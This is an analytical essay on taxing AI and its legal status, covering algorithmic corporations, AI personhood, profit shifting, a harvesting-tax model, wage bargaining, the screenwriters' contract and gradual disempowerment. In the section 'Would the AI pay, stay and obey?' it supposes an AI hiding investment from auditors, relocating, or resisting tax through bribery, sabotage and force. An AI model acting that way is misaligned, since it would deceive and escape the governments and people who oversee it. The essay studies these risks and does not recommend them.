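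Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They think holding humans liable won't be enough, because agents will make many decisions that no person reviews.

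Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. It acts only through a secure digital certificate, which the owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can pass on limited powers to other systems, such as permission to spend up to $500 on computing. A contract without the certificate doesn't bind the A-corp.

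Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp's property to produce thick identity. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly lose their assets and close. Those that survive should act fairly consistently and respond to fines, since a fine leaves less to spend on their goals. This is plausible for an A-corp that competes for customers, but less so for one whose owner covers its losses.

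The A-corp would solve much of a tax collector's problem, although it isn't a tax proposal. It would have a name, assets and a human owner, so Congress could apply corporate tax to it with few changes. An A-corp that earned $10 million would owe $2.1 million. Current law doesn't fully allow this, since Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily, so they discuss making them compulsory.

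### What if an AI could keep its earnings?

Salib and Goldstein have also argued for giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They reason that an AI which can't own anything or enforce a promise has little to lose by deceiving or disobeying people. If it could trade with people and keep what it earned, they argue, it would gain more from continued cooperation than from conflict. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The LessWrong post *Personhood for digital minds is good* also supports market rights and liability for AI but leaves voting rights for later.

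Letting an AI own its earnings would have much larger tax consequences than the A-corp, because officials can still attribute a human-owned A-corp's income to someone but couldn't do so with income that belongs to the AI itself. Unless Congress made the AI a taxpayer at the same time, it could sell claims processing tax-free, competing with both the insurer's claims handlers and companies that pay corporate tax.

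Congress would also have to define an AI's income. Suppose the AI earns $100,000 from the insurer and spends $60,000 on the computing power it needs to run. Whether it can deduct the $60,000 depends on whether computing is a business expense, like a corporation's electricity, or a personal one, like a claims handler's food. If the AI can deduct it, it has $40,000 of taxable income and owes $8,400 at the corporate rate. If it can't, it owes $21,000. Allowing the deduction seems better for computing that the AI uses to serve customers. But an AI with its own goals might use half of its computing for something else, and an auditor would have trouble separating the two uses.

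### Would personhood protect owners?

The most common objection to AI personhood is that it would let companies avoid responsibility. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood in this way and now want to extend it to robots. Ehrett, writing from a more conservative position, also expects AI personhood to shield AI companies from liability.

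Suppose an AI with $1 million in its account causes $50 million of damage. If only the AI is liable, the victims get 2 cents for each dollar they lost. This undercompensation is an especially strong objection to Avi-Yonah and colleagues' proposal, which rewards owners for putting an AI in a separate company by limiting their liability. They compare this with the way companies isolated their asbestos businesses, but that comparison does little to address the concern about victims.

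However, an insurer can already get similar protection by putting its AI agents in an ordinary subsidiary with little money, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Under the A-corp proposal, human owners could still be liable for harm that they could reasonably have prevented. Legislators could also require insurance, as they do for cars. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the problem without making AI a legal person. They would treat AI as a risky agent without intentions and hold the people who use it to a standard of reasonable care.

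If an AI owed tax and had no money, the IRS would face the same difficulty. Congress could make the AI's owner liable. When a US corporate group files a single tax return, each company in it is already liable for the whole group's tax.

### Moving profits and making copies

Making an AI a separate taxpayer would give its parent company another place to put profit. Suppose an AI earns $10 million and owes tax at 35 percent because of a bad harm score, while its parent pays 21 percent. If the parent charges the AI $9 million a year to use its own model weights, the group saves $1.26 million. The harm tax then depends on the price of something nobody else sells, which is already what makes transfer pricing so difficult.

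An AI could also be established wherever taxes are lowest. Carvalho (2019) argued in *Spiritus Ex Machina* that AI which no human controls might create new problems of profit shifting as well as worsen old ones, and proposed addressing them with rules on AI's personality and residence. Christina Dimitropoulou, another tax scholar, doubts that this would work. She argues that if an AI is a taxpayer where it resides, it will benefit from the same rules that now make its income hard to tax.

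Avi-Yonah and colleagues reply that the tax should go to the countries where the AI's users are. If 60 percent of an AI's users were in the United States, the US government could tax $6 million of its $10 million profit, wherever its owner had registered it. This would be much harder to avoid than a tax based on residence. But it would be just as hard to avoid if the company that owned the AI were the taxpayer, so it isn't a reason to make the AI a person.

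Owners could avoid tax by splitting income among copies of an AI system, a problem that corporations pose only in a mild form. If each system could earn $16,100 tax-free, the standard deduction for a single person in 2026, an owner could use 1,000 copies to shelter $16.1 million. The simplest solution is a flat tax with no exemption, because splitting the income would then not reduce the tax.

Until 2018, a small corporation paid only 15 percent tax on its first $50,000 of profit, which gave owners a reason to divide one business among many companies. Congress responded by making companies under common control share one set of tax brackets. The same rule could work for copies of an AI with a known owner, but it would be harder to apply to AI systems that owned themselves.

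Copies would also undermine the harm score. A company could delete an AI with a bad record and start again with an identical copy. Officials could prevent this by scoring the model and its owner together, but that would make it less useful to treat the AI as a separate person.

### States that ban AI personhood

Some American legislators want to settle the question in advance. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Thad Claggett in 2025, would declare that AI systems are not sentient and can't be legal persons. According to the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an AI system also could not marry, own property, hold a leadership position in a business or bear liability. Users would be liable instead, and developers and owners would have to prioritize safety.

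The bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists committee hearings on October 21 and November 4, 2025, and the bill's status page shows no committee report or vote by the full House. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

Idaho law has reserved legal personhood for human beings since 2022, excluding AI, animals and natural features. Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. Fox News describes a Missouri bill much like Ohio's.

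Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, finds that the Ohio bill would have no direct effect on the state's finances, which makes sense because Ohio currently collects no taxes from AI systems themselves. The bill would keep the attribution rule and prohibit an A-corp with an AI manager, at least for companies formed in Ohio.

State bans don't prevent Congress from creating an AI taxpayer, since federal law decides who owes federal tax. A trust owes federal income tax even though it traditionally isn't a legal person under state law. But property rights come mostly from the states. If every state barred AI systems from owning anything, an AI taxpayer would have no assets to pay with, and the IRS would have to collect from its owner.

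### Taxing an AI that owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood consider a much more distant possibility, in which AI owns all the capital and people earn nothing from work. Wage taxes then raise no money. A consumption tax doesn't help either, because the AI uses its income for its own purposes or reinvests it, and people have nothing to spend until the government taxes the AI.

They compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. If it takes too much now, there will be less later. The model has four parts:

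- **Capital.** The AI starts the year with capital K. By the end of the year, this has become A × K, which includes both what the capital produced and what is left of the capital itself. If A is 1.25, $100 becomes $125.
- **The AI's spending.** The AI uses d × K for its own purposes, which the government can't tax and people don't benefit from.
- **Human consumption.** The government takes a share τ of the rest and gives it to people, who consume τ × (A − d) × K.
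- **Growth.** The AI reinvests what remains, so it starts the next year with (1 − τ) × (A − d) × K.

The AI and the people each value spending by its logarithm, so an increase from $1 to $2 is worth as much as one from $100 to $200. Both also care less about the future than the present, with the AI giving next year's spending a weight of γ relative to this year's and people giving next year's consumption a weight of β.

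Suppose the AI spends the same share s of its resources every year. The parts of its total satisfaction that depend on s are

ln(s) / (1 − γ) + γ × ln(1 − s) / (1 − γ)².

The first term rises with s because the AI spends more of what it has. The second falls because the AI will have less capital later. The total is highest when s = 1 − γ, so the AI's spending rule is d = (1 − γ) × A. The tax rate doesn't appear in this rule because the terms are logarithmic. A higher tax therefore makes the AI poorer but doesn't change the share it spends.

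If the AI follows this rule, people consume τ × γ × A × K each year, and capital is multiplied by (1 − τ) × γ × A. The parts of people's total satisfaction that depend on the tax rate are

ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

This problem has the same form as the AI's, so the best tax rate is τ = 1 − β. If people value next year's consumption at 96 percent of this year's, β is 0.96 and the best rate is 4 percent. The best rate is lower when people are more patient.

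The next table starts with $100 of capital and assumes that γ × A is 1.2, so without tax, and after the AI's own spending, capital would grow by 20 percent a year.

| Tax rate | Human consumption now | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.80 | $19.80 | $335 |
| 10.6% | $12.70 | $25.70 | $106 |
| 20% | $24.00 | $16.00 | $7 |

At first, a 20 percent tax gives people five times as much as a 4 percent tax. But it shrinks the capital, and by the ninth year people are worse off than they would be at the lower rate.

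The 10.6 percent rate assumes that people are less willing to put off consumption than in the basic model, which Korinek and Lockwood think is probably true. They measure this willingness by σ, which is 1 in the basic model. There, fast growth increases the reward for saving but also reduces the need to save, because people will be richer later, and these effects cancel out. For other values of σ, the best rate is 1 − β^σ × (γA)^(σ − 1). With σ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, this is 1 − √(0.96 / 1.2), or about 10.6 percent.

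These rates apply to the capital as well as to what it earns, so they can take a larger share of the gain than a 21 percent corporate tax would. In the example, a 4 percent tax takes $4.80 of a $20 gain, or 24 percent, and the 10.6 percent tax takes about 63 percent. If the gain were only $3, the 4 percent tax would take $4.12 and the capital would shrink.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that the corporate income tax could be the starting point for the harvesting tax, since it already applies to legal persons that aren't human. The corporate tax would have to change a lot, because its deductions for equipment and interest now exempt most of the normal return, which the harvesting tax is meant to cover.

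The tax might not require AI personhood. They write that this situation could arise if a few very rich people owned the AI industry and reinvested nearly everything. The taxpayer could then be an ordinary corporation. If a government or a nonprofit ran the AI for people's benefit, it could simply give them a share 1 − β of the AI's resources each year.

### Would the AI pay, stay and obey?

The model assumes that the AI pays whatever it owes. Bogenschneider has argued that advanced AI systems would probably choose to tax themselves at high rates, because high income tax rates have accompanied rapid growth in nearly all human societies. That is weak evidence, since growth also makes it easier for governments to collect high taxes. He also acknowledges that an AI programmed without social norms might arrange its affairs to pay no tax.

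In the model, the AI is clearly better off paying no tax. A 4 percent tax leaves it with a third less capital after ten years and 71 percent less after thirty. The easiest way to evade the tax would be to describe investment as exempt spending. A new data center might be either, and the AI would know much more than the auditor about the data center's purpose.

The model also has only one government. Under the same equations, an AI with a γ of 0.96 would give up to 62 percent of its capital once to be free of a 4 percent tax forever. A more patient AI, with a γ of 0.99, would give up to 98 percent. If another country had no tax and moving there cost 10 percent of the AI's capital, the AI with a γ of 0.96 would stay only if its tax were no higher than about 0.4 percent, a tenth of the rate that is best for people.

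Taxing the AI where its users are wouldn't solve this, because an AI that works mainly for its own purposes has few users. Governments could tax data centers and power plants where they stand, but the AI could still build the next ones elsewhere. A rate of 4 percent therefore requires either agreement among nearly all countries or a way to stop capital from leaving.

An AI that resists taxation is a harder problem than one that relocates to avoid it. The 62 percent figure applies to any method of escape, including bribery, sabotage and force. An AI that owned all the capital would own the power plants, the communications networks and the computers that the tax agency used. The model assumes that the government can set a rate and collect it every year, but includes no means of making the AI pay.

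Salib and Goldstein's argument suggests that an AI might still pay if secure property and peaceful trade were worth more to it than the tax. That would depend on people having something the AI needed, but in this model they have no capital and do no work.

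## Which classification protects human bargaining power?

No classification of AI protects human bargaining power in every setting. Taxing AI like a worker can help employees get better pay, but only while AI costs nearly as much as they do. It does much less for citizens' bargaining power with their government, which may have less reason to listen to them once it no longer needs taxes on their wages.

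### How the price of AI limits pay

Suppose a bookkeeper's work is worth $90,000 a year to the insurer, and she could earn $50,000 elsewhere. Leaving aside taxes on her pay, any salary between those amounts makes both of them better off. If they split the difference, she earns $70,000. Then a vendor offers AI that does the same job for $60,000. The insurer now won't pay her more than that, and splitting the difference gives her $55,000. She earns $15,000 less, although the insurer hasn't bought any AI.

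A $10,000 tax on the AI raises the cap to $70,000 and her pay to $60,000. The same tax has different effects at other prices:

| Price of AI before tax | Her pay without the tax | Her pay with the tax | Revenue from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | 0 |
| $60,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 | 0 |
| $45,000 | AI replaces her | $52,500 | 0 |
| $30,000 | AI replaces her | AI replaces her | $10,000 |

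When the AI costs $60,000, the insurer owes no tax but pays the bookkeeper $5,000 more because of it, which is half the amount of the tax. When the AI costs $45,000, the tax saves her job. The insurer pays $7,500 more than the untaxed AI would have cost, but she earns only $2,500 more than she could elsewhere. The other $5,000 is wasted, because she could have done $50,000 worth of other work while the AI kept the books for $45,000. When the AI costs $30,000, she loses the job anyway. The insurer pays the tax and, if it has competitors, probably passes it on to customers. The tax therefore can't both protect a worker and raise money from the same job.

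The bookkeeper might gain less than this. A vendor with a large profit margin could cut its price from $60,000 to $50,000 to keep its customers, which would leave the cap unchanged. Legislators have also proposed much lower rates. The 3 percent starting rate in Representative Casar's bill would add $1,800 to the price of the AI and about $900 to the bookkeeper's pay.

Her protection would also be brief if AI kept getting cheaper. If the price fell by 38.5 percent a year, the slower of the two estimates in the section on token taxes, the AI would cost less than $50,000 after four and a half months without the tax, or after ten months with the $10,000 tax included.

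Her pay also depends on what other employers offer. If they can buy the same AI and her best alternative falls to $30,000, splitting the difference gives her only $45,000. A tax on every employer's AI would probably raise those offers too, so it would help her more than a charge on the insurer alone.

AI weakens strikes in the same way. Suppose 100 employees in her position, each earning $55,000, strike for a year. Without AI, the insurer loses $9 million worth of work and saves $5.5 million in pay, so the strike costs it $3.5 million. If it can immediately replace them with AI at $60,000 each, the strike costs it $500,000. The tax would raise that to $1.5 million.

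Higher productivity doesn't necessarily make up for lost bargaining power. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain's early industrial revolution, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated for about 40 years. They argue that the hand-weavers displaced by power looms lacked the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

### The screenwriters' contract

A union can also negotiate over how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, did so in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Under its contract with the studios, AI isn't a person and therefore isn't a "writer", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023). Text produced by AI therefore can't count as "literary material", as the WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains.

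Without these definitions, a studio could use AI to generate a rough script and offer a writer a reduced fee to fix it. Under the contract, the studio can't use the fact that AI produced the draft as a reason to pay less for the rewrite. It must tell the writer which material came from AI, and it can't force her to use a program such as ChatGPT, according to the guild's magazine, Written By.

The Washington Examiner reported that the deal stopped studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. That seems too strong, since the deal requires studios to disclose AI-generated material, which implies they can produce it. Studios can still generate text, but they can't use it to justify paying a writer less.

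Guild members approved the next contract in April 2026 with 90 percent in favor, according to WGA (2026). It runs until May 1, 2030, keeps the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that companies notify the guild in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The WGA summary mentions neither a veto nor a guaranteed payment. The new rule therefore gives the guild little power to stop studios from licensing scripts that make AI a better substitute for its members.

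The contract also protects writers' pay more than the number of jobs, since a minimum fee doesn't help a writer who isn't hired. In the same summary, the guild says its health fund is under strain partly because the industry has shrunk and employs fewer writers, though it doesn't attribute the decline to AI.

The insurer's claims handlers would have trouble getting similar terms. The guild bargains with all the major studios at once, so none of them can undercut the others by ignoring the contract. The studios also have a reason to employ human writers, because US copyright requires a human author. An insurer doesn't need copyright in a claims decision, and a competitor without a union could replace its staff with AI and charge lower premiums.

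### Would a government neglect people it doesn't need?

Citizens' bargaining power with their government depends on more than wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their governments without any AI system seizing power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about the incentives of governments and companies. For the state, their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

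1. Governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. Elections aren't the only reason.
2. If AI replaces most workers, governments will get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages.
3. Governments will then gain less from educating people and keeping them productive, so they will invest less in them.
4. People will also lose other ways to put pressure on the state. AI can replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and it can help the government detect protests early.
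5. Companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence policy, which makes the change hard to reverse.

People might still vote, but their votes would have less effect. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would be enough to cause this, even if no one intended it, because companies and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

In a democracy, the third step is weaker than it looks. American retirees pay little payroll tax, but politicians are very reluctant to cut Social Security because retirees vote. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI would have just as strong a reason to elect politicians who promised to tax AI and give them the money. The argument therefore relies heavily on the last two steps. If AI let a government ignore elections and suppress protest, people would be in serious trouble even if they still paid most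 of the taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress. That assumption could fail if people who see their influence shrinking use what remains of it to slow AI down.

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxing its people. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes provide 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that the "curse" will be taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway is their main example of a country that avoided the curse, so a government's sources of revenue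 can't be a reliable warning sign by themselves.

Even among autocracies, oil money has had very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths per 1,000 young children fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt, but doubt that this would hold with advanced AI, since surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless.

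### Does taxation lead to representation?

Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, tested the link between taxes and democracy in 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that governments tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to what the government spent on services, but not when taxes rose relative to people's incomes. People seem to demand a say when they pay more for the same services.

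Suppose a government spends $10,000 per person and collects $9,000 from each person in tax. If AI companies began to pay $6,000 of that $9,000, each person would pay $3,000 for the same services. Ross's result suggests that this should weaken the pressure for representation. But his data can't fully separate the effect of taxes from other changes in a country, and they don't show whether an established democracy decays when people's taxes fall.

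Oil revenue is more like AI revenue, and the evidence on whether it weakens democracy conflicts. Many studies had found that oil-rich countries are less democratic, but oil-rich and oil-poor countries also differ in other ways. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had benefited politically or been unaffected.

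Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the relationship changed around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as fast. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that lacked resources, which had moved much further toward democracy.

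Andersen and Ross argue that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Oil then began to help autocrats stay in power because they controlled the money. Choosing the date of a change after looking at the data can produce false patterns, but this pattern has a good historical explanation, and the result holds for any break date between 1982 and 1990. Andersen and Ross therefore have the stronger case for recent decades.

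Both studies mostly concern whether autocracies become democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is reassuring for the United States, though no oil discovery has replaced most of a country's workers, as advanced AI might.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Weigel (2020) worked with the provincial government on the study, *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. In 2016 the government began sending tax collectors door to door, and it chose at random which of the city's 356 neighborhoods to visit first. Collectors registered property owners and asked them to pay property tax on the spot. The share who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent.

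Weigel then measured how many residents attended a public meeting with officials or submitted an evaluation of the government. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighborhoods, an increase of 31 percent, even though taking part cost people roughly a day's household income. The effect did not appear to fade over an average of eight months.

People who paid the tax were no more likely to participate than those who didn't. Participation was linked to being registered as a taxpayer, especially among people who had not yet paid. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that the evidence best fits bargaining, in which people offer to pay in exchange for better government. This part of the evidence is weaker because the link with registration is only a correlation.

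The experiment shows that a new tax can make people demand more from a government, but not that the government meets those demands. ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries, cautions that the result concerns a first encounter with tax collectors and can't show what further taxation would do. It also notes that 75 percent of those at the meetings were men. If the bargaining explanation is right, it matters for AI because people with no income can't bargain by refusing to pay tax on it.

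Historians also disagree about how taxation led to representation in Europe. In the usual account, weak kings needed money and gave their subjects rights in return. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) argues that representation arose where the state was already strong and could tax even powerful nobles. If that is right, taxing the owners of AI may help keep a government representative, and a government too weak to tax them would probably also be unable to protect everyone else from them.

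### Comparing the classifications

The table compares four ways of treating AI by their effect on employees and on citizens.

| Treatment of AI | Employees facing an employer | Citizens facing the state |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed like labor | Better pay while AI costs nearly as much as they do | Helps only where it keeps people in work |
| Privately owned capital | No help from tax, but unions may win limits on AI | The state relies on AI's owners, who may be few |
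| Publicly owned capital | A large dividend makes it easier to refuse a bad job | Depends on whether voters control the money |
| Rights-holder | Little help if copies of an AI compete for work | AI systems may gain the influence that taxpayers have |

Taxing AI like labor may weaken the government's interest in keeping people employed. Under a tax on an imputed salary, the government could collect $25,300 a year whether the claims handler or an AI service did her job, so it would have no financial reason to prefer her. Irwin and colleagues use the comparison with rentier states to argue for passing a token tax soon, before governments lose their incentive to help people. A token tax could pay for benefits, but it is also revenue from AI, so by their own reasoning it wouldn't make the government need its citizens.

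If AI remains private capital, its owners gain the same power people in Kananga had to withhold revenue from the government, but on a much larger scale. A company that paid a tenth of a government's revenue could threaten to build its next data center elsewhere. This danger depends partly on how many people own the capital. If most households held enough AI shares to live on, the government would still need to tax them, and they could still withhold revenue. With stock ownership as unequal as it is today, most people would have neither wages nor much capital income.

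Public ownership wouldn't raise the cap on the bookkeeper's pay, because the AI would still cost the insurer $60,000. A dividend of $10,000 a year might help her hold out for a better offer, but the estimated $128 a year from a half stake in Anthropic would be too small to let anyone turn down a job.

Public ownership also most resembles the arrangement that Andersen and Ross found harmful, in which the state receives the profit. Norway avoided this problem, but it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A candidate who promised larger payments won the 2018 election, in which the dividend was a major issue.

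Alaskans thus kept a good deal of influence over a state government that hardly taxes them. But they also lived under a federal government that taxed them and whose courts protected their right to vote. A national AI fund would have no such government above it. If the government had given people their money, taxing their spending wouldn't make it depend on them either. With a 20 percent consumption tax, someone who spent a $30,000 dividend would return $5,000 of the government's own money.

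Giving AI systems the right to own their earnings could help employees if the systems refused to work cheaply. An AI that demanded $20,000 above its running costs would raise the cap on the bookkeeper's pay by that amount. But if the AI or its owner could make copies that competed for work, the price would fall back toward the cost of running them. Legal personhood could also undermine the screenwriters' definition, which depends on AI not being a person. The guild could probably fix that by requiring a writer to be human.

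AI rights look riskier for citizens than the other options. A government that relied on AI systems for revenue would have to consider the systems' goals, much as rulers once had to consider taxpayers' demands. The systems could also compete with people for land and energy, which Kulveit and colleagues warn could make necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. Property rights for AI would make it harder for a government to reserve land and energy for people.
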